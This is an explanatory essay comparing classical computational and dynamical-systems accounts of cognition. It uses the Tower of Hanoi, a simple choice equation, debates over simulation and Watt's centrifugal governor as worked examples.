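# Dynamical-systems accounts of mind and classical computation: are they opposed?

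## What is a computational model of problem solving, and what is a dynamical one?

Computationalism is the thesis that cognition, including perception, memory, planning and problem solving, is computation. In the classical version, a mind computes by performing step-by-step operations on discrete symbols, much as an ordinary computer program does. Dynamicism is the view that we understand cognition best as the behaviour of a dynamical system, which is a set of variables that change together over time according to a rule. The solar system is the standard example. Since the early 1990s, some dynamicists have held that their view, if correct, shows that cognition is not computation. Other researchers think the two views conflict less than that, or not at all.

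In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Michael Rescorla objects to the phrase "the computer metaphor" because computationalists claim that the mind literally is a computing system, not just that it resembles one. Computational modelling means using computers or algorithms to describe, simulate or predict a process, and it doesn't imply that the process itself computes. Meteorologists model storms on computers without supposing that storms compute, and dynamicists run their equations on digital computers too.

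Both ideas predate the dispute between them. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing defined exactly what it is to follow a procedure mechanically, and in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts suggested that something like a Turing machine could serve as a model of the mind. In 1952 Ross Ashby, working in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, proposed that dynamical models might account for all of cognition. According to Port's *Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (2000), little direct work followed because researchers lacked both the mathematics and the computing power to run such models. Symbolic artificial intelligence became dominant instead. An early success, the Logic Theorist program of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Connectionism, which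 models cognition with networks of simple neuron-like units, brought graded quantities back in the 1980s, and in the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder, Port, the developmental psychologist Esther Thelen and others made dynamicism a research programme of its own. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind*, computationalism is still among the most influential and most contentious approaches to the mind.

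### Algorithms, symbols and Turing's machine

An algorithm is an explicit procedure for answering a question, broken into steps that require no ingenuity. In long division, for example, a pupil who can recognise the ten digits and apply the rules in order will get the right answer even without understanding why the method works. The digits are symbols, which here means marks from a finite set that are clearly distinct from one another, so no digit lies halfway between a 3 and a 4.

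Turing reduced this kind of activity to its simplest parts. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each of which is blank or holds one symbol, and a scanner that sits at one cell at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. At each step the scanner can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell left or right. A finite table lists the next operation and the scanner's next state for every combination of internal state and scanned symbol, and nothing else affects what happens.

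A very small machine can add one to a number written as a row of strokes. Its scanner starts on the leftmost stroke in state A, and its instruction table has two lines. If the machine is in state A and the scanner is on a stroke, the scanner moves right and the machine stays in A. If the machine is in state A and the scanner is on a blank, the machine writes a stroke and enters state B, which has no instructions, so it halts. Given four strokes, the scanner moves right four times and reaches a blank, where the machine writes a stroke and halts with five strokes on the tape.

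Turing argued that a suitable Turing machine could carry out any symbolic procedure that a person could carry out by rule. He also proved that there is a universal machine, which can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine if its tape contains that machine's table in code. Personal computers come close to being universal machines, but their memory is limited.

A computationalist need not believe that the brain contains anything like a Turing machine's tape. As Rescorla notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical theory is a family of views, and its defenders depart from Turing's original model by allowing finite memory, probabilistic transitions, and many processors working in parallel. They also need not hold that the mind is programmable, since most Turing machines are not. Critics who object that the mind is unlike a desktop computer are therefore often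 rejecting a claim that classical theorists don't have to accept.

### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

The machine would run the same way if the strokes on its tape meant nothing to us. Newell and Simon thought that intelligence needed more than this. Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975; printed in 1976), defines a physical symbol system. Such a system contains physical patterns, called symbols, which combine into larger structures called expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Two further conditions connect the symbols to something beyond themselves. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect that object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process.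 A stored memory address is a simple example of designation, because a program can use it to access whatever is stored there.

The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Sufficiency means that a large enough physical symbol system, organised in the right way, could show intelligence as broad as people's. Necessity means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, is a physical symbol system. A dynamicist about the human mind has to deny the necessity claim but can accept the sufficiency claim, since it could be true of machines without settling how people's minds work.

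Newell and Simon proposed this as an empirical generalisation that could prove false, and compared it to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells. They pointed to programs that solved problems, and to others whose steps matched those of people thinking aloud. They also counted the absence of a specific competitor as evidence. They argued that behaviourism and Gestalt psychology had never shown how their proposed mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and that both were vague enough to be given an information-processing reading. That was a fair point against those schools in 1975, but such evidence holds only until someone produces a competitor, as the dynamicists of the 1990s set out to do.

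### Problem solving as search

On Newell and Simon's account, a physical symbol system solves problems by searching. It has a problem when it has a way to generate candidate solutions and a way to test them, but no way to generate a solution directly. In chess, for example, checkmate is simple to test for, but there is no known method for generating winning moves. A player can look ahead, but the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves. If each position allows thirty continuations, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, positions four moves ahead. Intelligence lies largely in not having to examine most of them. Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches, while the chess programs of the day might generate a million.

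The General Problem Solver, a program Newell, Shaw and Simon developed in about 1957, was an attempt to build the selective part of problem solving into a general mechanism. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they wrote that a theory of problem solving should predict how someone will perform on a given task and identify the processes involved and the mechanisms that perform them. A running program can do both, which is a good part of why psychologists adopted the method.

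The standard illustration is the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs, one of which holds a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player must transfer the stack to another peg, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, uses the puzzle to explain the basic vocabulary. A state is a configuration of discs on pegs, or the solver's internal coding of one. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, such as moving a disc. Its preconditions are that the disc is on top of its peg and smaller than any disc on the destination peg. States and operators define the problem space, the discrete set of situations that legal moves can reach.

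The whole problem space for three discs fits on a page. Freiberger (2012), in *The Tower of Hanoi*, codes each position as a triple whose numbers give the pegs of discs 1, 2 and 3, from smallest to largest, so in (1,3,1) the middle disc is on peg 3 and the other two are on peg 1. Each disc can be on any of three pegs, and size fixes the order on each peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 positions. The shortest route from (1,1,1) to (3,3,3) takes seven moves. Disc 3 cannot move until the two smaller discs are stacked on the spare peg, which takes three moves; then it moves once, and the smaller discs need three more moves to follow it. The same reasoning gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so the original puzzle with eight discs takes at least 255 moves through a space of 6,561 positions. In Newell and Simon's theory, the solver produces only the positions its search passes through, by applying operators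 to the current state, so it does not need to hold the whole space in mind.

The General Problem Solver chooses its operators by means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks out the most important difference, and looks for an operator to reduce it in a table that pairs kinds of difference with relevant operators. If the operator's preconditions hold, the program applies it. If they do not, the program makes meeting them a subgoal and repeats the cycle on that subgoal. Newell and Simon's example, which Anderson repeats, is a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the staff that he or she wants one, and needs to find a telephone to do so.

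In the three-disc puzzle the most important difference is the largest disc out of place. Disc 3 has to get to peg 3, and disc 2 is in the way. Disc 2 therefore has to go to peg 2, and disc 1 is in the way of that. So disc 1 moves first, and the rest unwinds from there:

| Move | Unfinished goals, outermost first | Action | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disc 3 to peg 3; disc 2 to peg 2; disc 1 to peg 3 | disc 1 to peg 3 | (3,1,1) |
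| 2 | disc 3 to peg 3; disc 2 to peg 2 | disc 2 to peg 2 | (3,2,1) |
| 3 | disc 3 to peg 3; disc 1 to peg 2 | disc 1 to peg 2 | (2,2,1) |
| 4 | disc 3 to peg 3 | disc 3 to peg 3 | (2,2,3) |
| 5 | disc 2 to peg 3; disc 1 to peg 1 | disc 1 to peg 1 | (1,2,3) |
| 6 | disc 2 to peg 3 | disc 2 to peg 3 | (1,3,3) |
| 7 | disc 1 to peg 3 | disc 1 to peg 3 | (3,3,3) |

Move 3 takes disc 1 off the peg where it has to end up. A solver who only made moves that left the position looking more like the goal would refuse that move and stay stuck at (3,2,1). The subgoal of clearing peg 3 for the largest disc justifies the move.

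People seem to work this way. Anderson quotes a participant in a study by Neves who began a larger version of the puzzle with "The 4 has to go to the 3". The participant noticed that disc 3 was in the way, decided to put it on post 2, noticed that disc 1 was blocking that move, and moved disc 1. Anderson and a colleague also found that the time people take over a move correlates strongly with the number of subgoals they must set before it. In the seven-move solution, we would therefore expect a long pause before move 1, which needs three new goals, a shorter one before move 5, which needs two, and almost none before moves 2, 4 and 6.

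This is good evidence for nested goals, but weaker evidence that the goals are symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, because a puzzle made of separate pegs and legal moves is easy to describe in discrete terms whatever goes on in the solver's head. Anderson, who mostly admires the theory, has a different complaint, which is that a deterministic program does little to explain why the same person solving the same puzzle twice takes different routes, makes different slips and spends different amounts of time on the same step. To address this, he gave each rule a strength that grows with practice. So by the early 1980s a leading symbolic theory of problem solving included a graded quantity, and no one concluded that the theory had ceased to be computational.

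### A choice as a process of change

Port gives a workable general definition of a dynamical model: several measurable quantities change at once, each depending on the others, and equations specify how they change over measured time. Writers disagree about how broadly to apply the term. A single equation with one variable is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

Suppose that someone is choosing between two options, left and right, and let x measure which way the person is leaning. Positive values are a leaning to the right, negative values a leaning to the left, and zero is perfect indecision. The leaning changes according to

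dx/dt = h + x − x³

The expression dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, positive when x is rising and negative when it is falling. Because of the term x, a slight preference strengthens itself. The term −x³ has little effect while x is small but outweighs the term x when x is large, which keeps the preference within bounds. The quantity h is a parameter, meaning that it affects how x changes but is not affected by x. Here it can stand for how strongly the evidence favours the right-hand option. The state space is the set of all values x can take, in this case a line, and a decision is a path along that line.

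When h = 0, the evidence is even. At x = 0.5 the rate is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so the leaning to the right grows. At x = 1.5 the rate is 1.5 − 3.375 = −1.875, so the leaning shrinks. At x = 1 the rate is zero. From any starting point to the right of zero, x moves towards 1 and stays there, which makes +1 an attractor. By symmetry, −1 is another. The rate is also zero at x = 0, but the slightest push to either side sends x towards one of the attractors. The slope of the right-hand side of the equation is 1 − 3x². It equals −2 at both attractors, so small disturbances die away there, and +1 at zero, so they grow.

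Solving the equation also gives how long the choice takes. From a starting lean of 0.1, x takes about 3.0 units of time to reach 0.9, and from 0.01 it takes about 5.3, so near-ties take longer to resolve. The model has no step that compares the options and selects one.

If the evidence slightly favours the right, with h = 0.2, there are still two attractors, but they shift to about +1.09 and −0.88, and the dividing point between them moves from 0 to about −0.21. Someone who starts with a slight lean to the left, say −0.1, will now end up on the right, but someone firmly settled on the left will stay there.

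As h increases further, the left-hand attractor and the dividing point move together until they meet and disappear. This happens where the rate of change and its slope are both zero. The slope, 1 − 3x², is zero at x ≈ −0.577, and substituting that value into the equation gives h ≈ 0.385. Mitchener's *Cusp Catastrophe How-to* derives the same condition for a more general equation, in which x is multiplied by a second parameter, r. The collisions then occur at r = 3x² and h = −2x³, so r = 1 gives h ≈ ±0.385. Once h passes 0.385, there is no attractor on the left. A person whose state was there moves to the attractor near +1.15, although the evidence has changed only slightly. Mathematicians call such a qualitative change in a system's possible behaviours a bifurcation.

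If h falls back below 0.385, the left-hand attractor reappears, but x stays near the right-hand one until h drops below −0.385. When the evidence is at, say, h = 0.1, the person's position therefore depends on their earlier position. This dependence on history, which physicists call hysteresis, comes from the form of the equation alone, since the model has no separate store of past choices.

When h = 0 and the second parameter, r, is below zero, the only attractor is x = 0, and every leaning fades into indecision. When r rises above zero, x = 0 becomes unstable and two new attractors branch off at plus and minus the square root of r. Numeric Jungle (2026) explains that they come as a pair because the equation is symmetric between left and right, and that any bias, such as a nonzero h, breaks this symmetry. A rise in r could be read as the moment when a person who has only been looking at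 two options comes under pressure to pick one.

Roxin and Ledberg (2008), in *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, give some reason to think that an equation this small is relevant to brains. Neuroscientists had modelled recordings from monkeys choosing between two options, using networks in which two populations of neurons, one for each option, compete until one wins. Roxin and Ledberg showed that such networks generally reduce to a single equation in one variable, nonlinear like this one but with random noise added, and that the reduced equation can fit behavioural data closely. The reduction does not get rid of representation, because the firing rates of the two populations in the original networks represent the two choices.

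Attractors also appear in models of movement, which involve no choice between options. Port describes work from the 1960s that treats a reaching arm as a heavily damped mass on a spring. To reach for a cup, the nervous system sets the spring's resting position to the cup's location, and the arm settles there from wherever it starts, without anything calculating its trajectory in advance. The model explains why the arm moves fastest in the middle of the reach and why it recovers when knocked off course.

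Coupling needs a second variable. Suppose two people are making the same choice together and each is swayed by the other's leaning. Call the leanings x and y, and let each take the place of the evidence in the other's equation, multiplied by a number c for the strength of the influence:

dx/dt = cy + x − x³
dy/dt = cx + y − y³

The state space is now a plane, with one point for every combination of leanings. At c = 0.2 the pair can settle into agreement, with both leanings near +1.10 or both near −1.10, or into a lasting disagreement, with one near +0.89 and the other near −0.89. Once c exceeds 0.5, the disagreements are no longer attractors, and from almost any start the two people end up on the same side. We can't predict x by solving for y first and then treating it as an input, because x influences y throughout. Models of neural populations have the same form on a larger scale. *Stochastic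 Dynamics Underlying Cognitive Stability and Flexibility* begins with five coupled equations, for four competing excitatory populations and a shared inhibitory one, and reduces them to three variables.

### Van Gelder's contrasts

The models of the puzzle-solver and the chooser look very different. In 1998 van Gelder, whose "dynamical hypothesis" is the best-known formulation of dynamicism, listed the ways the computational and dynamical approaches differ. He described most of these differences as tendencies in what researchers on each side focus on or usually assume, which affects how much we can conclude from them.

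He observed that computationalists focus mainly on states and treat change as whatever leads from one state to the next, while dynamicists focus on the change itself. The Tower of Hanoi fits his description well, because the solution is a list of positions and the theory doesn't describe how the hand carries disc 2 between them. The choice equation primarily describes rates of change. But a table of operators also determines how states change, and the equation also determines which states are possible, so the difference seems to lie more in what researchers find interesting than in the kind of system they study.

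The contrast between internal structure and position is more fundamental. The position (3,2,1) has parts, and the rules apply to those parts. For example, disc 3 cannot move to peg 3 because the 3 in the first slot means that the smaller disc 1 is already there. A leaning of x = 0.6 has no parts, and only its location relative to the attractors and the dividing point matters. Symbolic programs can also use distance. Newell and Simon describe best-first search, in which a program continues from whichever node appears closest to the goal. But a best-first program computes an estimate of distance and then uses it to choose the next node, whereas in the equation the distances directly set the speed and direction of change, and no further process reads them.

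Van Gelder next contrasts how the two kinds of system interact with the outside world. On the computational picture, an input sets the initial state, the system runs through its operations, and it halts with an output. On the dynamical picture, outside influence is continuous, like the incoming signal that modifies a radio while it plays, and two systems that influence each other this way are coupled. The stroke-adding machine fits the computational picture exactly, but many working programs do not. A chess program takes in a new position after each of its opponent's moves, and an operating system is not meant to halt at all. These programs still receive input in separate packets, so the remaining difference is continuity, and perhaps the mutual influence that makes it impossible to say where the input ends.

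The contrast between serial and parallel change is the least useful for distinguishing computational models from dynamical ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, one disc moves while the others stay put, whereas in the coupled equations both leanings change at every instant. But Newell and Simon treated seriality as a practical consequence of limited resources, since a system that can do only a little in any short period might as well be doing one thing at a time. Classical theorists can also let many processors work at once.

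Van Gelder also contrasts the two approaches on timing and representation. Dynamicists care about when things happen, while computationalists care about the order in which they happen, a difference that has its own supporting argument. Computationalists find representations in static arrangements of symbols, while dynamicists find them in attractors, trajectories or parameter settings, though a few do without representations.

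Port, a committed dynamicist, does not think any of this rules out symbols. He accepts that people may operate serially on discrete symbols when they do arithmetic or form a sentence, and he asks only for an account of how continuous brain processes produce that discreteness. He also points out that engineers rely on attractors inside digital computers. Each memory cell has two, and its voltage settles into one of them before the next tick of the clock. An equation with resting states at +1 and −1 could roughly model one bit.

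Pronovost (2006), in *Of computations and dynamic systems*, goes further and argues that dynamicists confuse computation in general with physical symbol systems, so their arguments apply only to the latter. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how broadly "computation" is defined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* distinguishes a loose sense, which includes all information processing, from a strict sense, which includes only digital procedures like Turing's. It also notes that some versions of computationalism admit analog computation, which works with continuously varying physical quantities. A leaning that drifts towards +1 is not computation in the strict sense, but it might be in the broader ones. Which difference between the two outlooks, if any, makes a dynamical account of the mind non-computational?

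## Does simulating a mind on a computer show that the mind computes?

Most dynamical models have no exact solution, so researchers run them on digital computers to find out what they imply. The choice equation with even evidence, dx/dt = x − x³, can be solved exactly, but it shows how such a program works. The programmer picks a short time step, say 0.1. At each step the program calculates the rate of change, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds the result to x. From a starting lean of 0.1, the rate is 0.099, so the next value is 0.1099. The rate there is about 0.1086, which gives 0.1208. On the thirty-first step x passes 0.9, at a simulated time of 3.1, compared with 3.0 for the exact solution. Shorter steps reduce the difference. A pupil could do all of this arithmetic by rule, so the computer is doing classical computation throughout. Does it follow that a person whose leaning obeys the equation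 is computing too?

Computationalism is the claim that the brain is a computer. People who think a simulation shows that the mind computes usually confuse this claim with two others: that a computer could calculate what the brain does, and that a computational description of the brain is useful. Both of these can be true of a system that isn't a computer, such as the solar system. Astronomers calculate the positions of the planets very accurately from Newton's laws, but nobody concludes that the planets compute their orbits. Step-by-step descriptions of the planets are also useful. Sailors have navigated by almanacs that list the planets' positions day by day, even though the planets move continuously.

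Van Gelder describes the mistake as confusing "computational" with "computable". He compares the two words to "employer" and "employee", since "computational" describes what does the computing and "computable" describes what gets computed. The theory of computation originally covered functions on whole numbers, but Turing and later theorists used approximation to extend it to real numbers and differential equations. Van Gelder calls a system computable if a computable function governs its behaviour. The solar system of classical mechanics is computable in this sense, and he thinks that most if not all of the dynamical systems that matter to cognitive science are too.

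Van Gelder's case against computationalism therefore doesn't depend on finding something people do that no computer could calculate. Two of his critics, Robert French and Elizabeth Thomas, missed this. They challenged him to name the functions that cognition needs and a Turing machine can't compute, and asked whether he meant that no digital device could ever be a cognitive agent. He hadn't claimed that such functions exist. He had also limited his hypothesis to people and other evolved animals, and took no position on whether digital computers could think.

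A classical computer's behaviour is always computable, so proof that some human performance was uncomputable would refute the classical theory. A successful simulation doesn't confirm the theory in the same way, because we would expect to be able to simulate the brain whether it was a computer or something more like a solar system.

In a cognitive science textbook, José Luis Bermúdez argues that dynamical models are compatible with information-processing ones because they work at a higher level of abstraction. A dynamical model of a traffic jam leaves out engines and petrol, but the cars still need them. In the same way, when we have a model of how a cognitive system changes over time, we still need an account of what makes those changes possible. In an online exchange about this passage, one commenter objected that it begged the question, because we already know that cars have engines, whereas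 van Gelder doubts that there is any computation underneath the dynamics. The commenter added that an algorithm might adequately describe a brain process as a series of states without the mechanism being computational. Another participant found this puzzling, given how well computational models predict what brains do. But astronomers' programs also predict what planets do, and that doesn't show that planets compute. Bermúdez is right to want a mechanism, but neurons and their connections could provide one, and whether they compute would still be an open question.

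### The computer as model and as tool

In van Gelder's diagram of modelling, both kinds of research involve a person, an abstract model and a digital computer, but the computer plays a different role in each. A classical theorist supposes that the person is a digital computer, writes a program as the abstract model, and runs it on a machine that implements it. If the theory is right, the person, the program and the machine all have the same computational structure. The General Problem Solver actually sets subgoals, which is why Anderson's data on people's pauses count as evidence for the theory. The match extends only as far as the theorist intends, since the machine also allocates memory and formats its output, and nobody attributes those operations to the person.

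In dynamical modelling, the theorist claims that the equations resemble the person, but makes no such claim about the computer. The computer calculates approximately what the equations imply, and the researcher compares the results with the data. Someone with pencil and paper could do the same calculations. The laptop multiplies x by itself to get x³, but a dynamicist has no reason to look for multiplication in the head of the person being modelled.

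The two roles differ in what happens when the programmer substitutes a faster algorithm. If the new algorithm gives the same values for x, the dynamical theory is unchanged. But a faster way of solving the Tower of Hanoi that sets no subgoals would be a different psychological theory, even if it produced the same seven moves.

### Garson's computational competitor

The philosopher James Garson thought this left a difficulty. Suppose a dynamicist models a cognitive process with nonlinear equations that nobody can solve. The only practical way to learn what they imply is to simulate them digitally, because analog machines are inaccurate and their results are hard to reproduce. Everything the dynamicist learns about the model's behaviour then comes from a digital program that meets van Gelder's own conditions for a classical model. Its variables have discrete values, since the machine stores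 a limited number of digits. Its time advances in steps, an algorithm determines each step, and the variables have an interpretation, such as a person's leaning. So every dynamical model that researchers can actually study has a classical competitor that, for all they know, behaves in exactly the same way. The difficulty is to explain why researchers shouldn't adopt the competitor, given that the classical approach is better established.

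Garson agreed that calculating a planet's orbit doesn't make the planet a computer. But we can explore planets and check that they contain no calculating machinery, whereas the two sides disagree about the machinery of cognition. He proposed looking at how the brain could implement each model. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which planets ride on circles that themselves ride on circles, can be made to match Newton's predictions. We reject it partly because what we know about matter rules out gigantic rings and pivots in the sky. Garson hoped neuroscience would rule out symbols in a similar way, and he pointed to neural networks that had learned simple language tasks without anything resembling strings of symbols. He was arguing on the dynamicists' side, but thought they had no decent case until they could explain how brains implement their models.

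Van Gelder replied that the two models don't really behave in the same way. When he computes the path of a falling body, nothing accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second. The computer produces a symbolic description of a fall, which is a different kind of thing from a fall, however accurate it is. Because the models differ in this way, he argued, researchers can compare them by ordinary standards such as simplicity, even if they know nothing about the brain.

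This is convincing about falling but less so about choosing. If an engineer connected the laptop to two buttons, so that it pressed the right-hand one when x passed 0.9, it would do what participants do in many decision experiments. When the behaviour to be explained is producing an answer, a computationalist can reasonably say that the program produces one too.

The appeal to simplicity is stronger, because Garson's competitor could be any of many programs. They could use steps of 0.1 or 0.01, store eight digits or sixteen, and calculate x − x³ by subtracting x³ from x or by multiplying x by 1 − x². As theories of the person, these programs imply different intermediate results, and nothing in the original data favours one over another. The dynamicist asserts only the equation that they all approximate. A classical theorist could turn one of them into a serious rival by committing to its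 particular steps and looking for signs of them in people's timing or errors, as Anderson did with subgoals. Until someone does, there is no evidence for the detail that the competitor adds to the equation.

### Is the choice of model only a matter of convenience?

Bruce Bridgeman, a psychologist, doubted that dynamical and algorithmic accounts compete, because both are just models and neither is a literal description of a brain. In a neuron, graded voltages spread across the membrane, fade with distance and time, and add together. If their sum passes a threshold, the cell fires. Bridgeman remarked that if the spreading voltages are not a dynamical system, it is hard to imagine what would be. But theorists since McCulloch and Pitts have also found it useful to treat the neuron as a digital device that adds up its inputs.

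Bridgeman made the same point about one of van Gelder's main examples, Jerome Busemeyer and Jim Townsend's decision field theory. In that model, possible gains and losses, weighted by attention, feed into preferences that build up until one triggers an action. Bridgeman recognised the model's diagram as a slightly modified Perceptron, an early neural network, with a couple of recursive calculations added at the end. He concluded that the choice between differential equations and Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, is "largely a pragmatic one".

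Van Gelder answered as a realist, someone who thinks that a successful scientific model describes what is actually there. The planets move as they do because the solar system has a certain structure, and a pocket calculator gives the right answers because it really is a certain kind of digital computer. A brain may fit both a dynamical and a computational description, but either could still be literally true. He offered little argument for realism beyond its agreement with common sense, and left it to Bridgeman to show that it was wrong.

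A simple case supports him. Suppose one calculator multiplies 7 by 8 by adding up eight sevens, while another looks up the answer in a stored table. Their answers agree, and a user can think of them in whichever way is convenient, but how each one multiplies is a fact about the machine. The adding calculator takes about ten times as long over 7 × 80 as over 7 × 8, and if a fault wipes one entry from the table, the other calculator gets only that product wrong. Bridgeman's pragmatism makes good sense for deciding how much detail to include in a model of a neuron. It is harder to accept when the question is whether people solve the Tower of Hanoi by storing subgoals, because storing subgoals would affect how long they take and which mistakes they make.

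### When a simulation is also the real thing

So far the question has been whether people compute. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked instead whether running the right program would be enough to give a computer a mind. He thought not, and accused those who disagreed of confusing simulation with duplication. He wrote that no one expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

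Some simulations do duplicate what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does arithmetic, and one that simulates a chess opponent really plays chess. A sum can be done with beads, gears or transistors, but rain has to be made of water. Searle's comparison therefore works only if minds are more like rain than like sums.

Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, argues that simulating cognition, like simulating rain, does not reproduce it. His own example is a furnace. A computer can simulate a furnace's causal structure but can't heat a house, because heating is a dynamical property, not a computational one. He thinks the same is true of cognition, and that we are tempted to think otherwise only because no one but the thinker can observe thinking. Harnad uses "dynamical" to refer to a thing's physical powers, which is not quite what van Gelder means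 by it.

Harnad was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that minds are more like sums. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), Chalmers defines a computation as an abstract specification of causal organisation, the pattern in which a system's states bring about other states. A physical system implements the computation if its own causal structure mirrors that pattern. Every physical system implements some computation, including a stomach, but that isn't what makes a stomach digest, since Chalmers's desktop workstation could implement the same computation without digesting anything. He argues that having a mind, unlike digestion, is an organisational invariant, meaning a property shared by every system with the same causal organisation.

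In his argument about conscious experience, Chalmers asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons, a few at a time, with silicon chips that interact with their neighbours in exactly the same way. If experience depended on the material, then at some stage switching between a neural circuit and its silicon copy would change the person's experience back and forth. But the person would never notice or report the change, because their causal organisation would stay the same throughout. Chalmers finds this too implausible to accept. Harnad considers the argument invalid, because we should expect a difference that only the thinker could detect if cognition is like heat but invisible from outside.

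Chalmers later replied that "causal structure" has two meanings. It can include the specific nature of the parts, in which case a simulated furnace lacks the furnace's causal structure. It can also mean only the pattern of interaction, which a computer can share with a furnace without giving off heat. This distinction clarifies the terms but doesn't settle whether a mind needs more than the pattern. Measuring behaviour couldn't settle it either, since the thought experiment holds behaviour fixed. Chalmers's position is easiest to accept for problem solving. A program that finds the seven moves of the Tower of Hanoi has solved the puzzle, whatever hardware it runs on. Searle, who allowed that his adding machine could calculate, could accept this and still deny that the program understood what it was doing.

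On Chalmers's view, a simulation that duplicated the chooser's mind would have to reproduce the interacting parts that produce the chooser's outputs, in enough detail, as well as the outputs themselves. The thirty-one-step program reproduces the rise of x, but nothing in it corresponds to the competing groups of neurons from which x might arise. If a more detailed simulation did duplicate the mind, the mind would be computational in the sense that implementing the right computation would be enough to have it. Chalmers calls this "minimal computationalism" and considers it compatible with a very wide range of empirical approaches. Someone could therefore believe that a simulated brain would think and still agree with van Gelder that human thinking consists of changing quantities instead of operations on symbols.

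Searle's rainstorm gives dynamicists little help either, because his objection applies to any purely formal model. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes to reproduce the pattern of firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle denied that the man, the pipes or the two together would understand Chinese.

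## Does Watt's steam-engine governor work without computing?

Nobody knows exactly how brains work, so it is hard to use one as an example of something that doesn't compute. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), van Gelder instead used the centrifugal governor, a device James Watt added to the steam engine, because engineers understand it completely. According to *The Things We Do*, Watt invented it in 1788. Feedback devices already existed, such as the fantails that kept windmills facing the wind, but Watt's was the first to attract worldwide attention.

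The governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed, which weavers want when the engine drives their looms. An engine that drives a row of looms through a flywheel slows down when someone connects another loom and speeds up when the boiler pressure rises. So someone or something has to open the throttle valve to let more steam into the pistons when the engine slows, and close it when the engine speeds up.

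### Two ways to govern an engine

Van Gelder first imagined how a programmer would do this:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two agree, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it needs to change, and calculate the valve adjustment that would change it by that amount.
4. Adjust the valve.
5. Go back to step 1.

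*Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler 1993), which works from a 1992 version of the argument, lists the parts a computational governor would need: a speed gauge, a pressure gauge, a device to find the discrepancy in speed, another to calculate the adjustment, a mechanism to move the valve, and an executive to run everything in order. The parts pass each other numbers that stand for speeds, pressures and valve positions.

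Watt's governor has a vertical spindle, which the flywheel turns through gears. Two arms hang from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, closing the valve as they rise and opening it as they fall. All of this happens at once, with no separate stages of measuring, calculating or adjusting.

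### The equations

Van Gelder described the arms with a differential equation. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, derives the same equation from the physics of a pendulum on a rotating hinge:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cosθ sinθ − (g/l) sinθ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, which is zero when the arm hangs straight down. The left-hand side is the arm's angular acceleration, the rate at which its speed of swing changes. The engine's speed is ω, in radians per second, and n is the gear ratio, so the spindle turns at nω. The strength of gravity is g, about 9.81 metres per second squared, l is the arm's length, and r measures friction at the hinge. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third slows the arm's swing in either direction.

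When an arm holds a steady angle, its speed of swing and its acceleration are both zero. Setting them to zero leaves two possibilities. Either the arm hangs straight down, or

cosθ = g / (l(nω)²)

If the arms are 0.4 metres long and the spindle turns at 6 radians per second, a little under one turn a second, cosθ is 9.81/(0.4 × 36), or about 0.68, and the arms settle at about 47 degrees. At 7 radians per second, cosθ is about 0.50 and they settle at 60 degrees. Below about 4.95 radians per second, the formula gives a cosine greater than one, so the arms can only hang down. As the spindle passes that speed, the hanging position becomes unstable and a raised one branches off from it. This is a bifurcation like the one in the choice equation, where two preferences replaced indecision.

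The equation also describes how the arms move before they settle. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 6 to 7 radians per second while the arms are at 47 degrees, the arms accelerate outward at about 6.5 radians per second squared. With little friction, they swing back and forth around 60 degrees about once a second until they settle.

The engine needs an equation of its own, which Weinberger takes from Newton's second law for rotating bodies:

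I dω/dt = P₁ − P

P₁ is the turning force from the steam, P is the opposing force from the load, and I is the inertia of the moving parts. The engine speeds up when P₁ is greater than P and slows down when P₁ is smaller. P₁ depends on the arms' angle, θ, because the valve opening does. The engine's speed also appears in the equation for the arms, so the two equations are coupled.

### From no representations to no computation

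Van Gelder argues that the governor contains no representations, because nothing inside it stands for the engine's speed. He takes computation, in the sense that matters to cognitive science, to be the manipulation of representations in ways that respect what they mean. On this account, the governor has no representations to manipulate and so doesn't compute, although it does a job that a programmer would naturally give to a computer.

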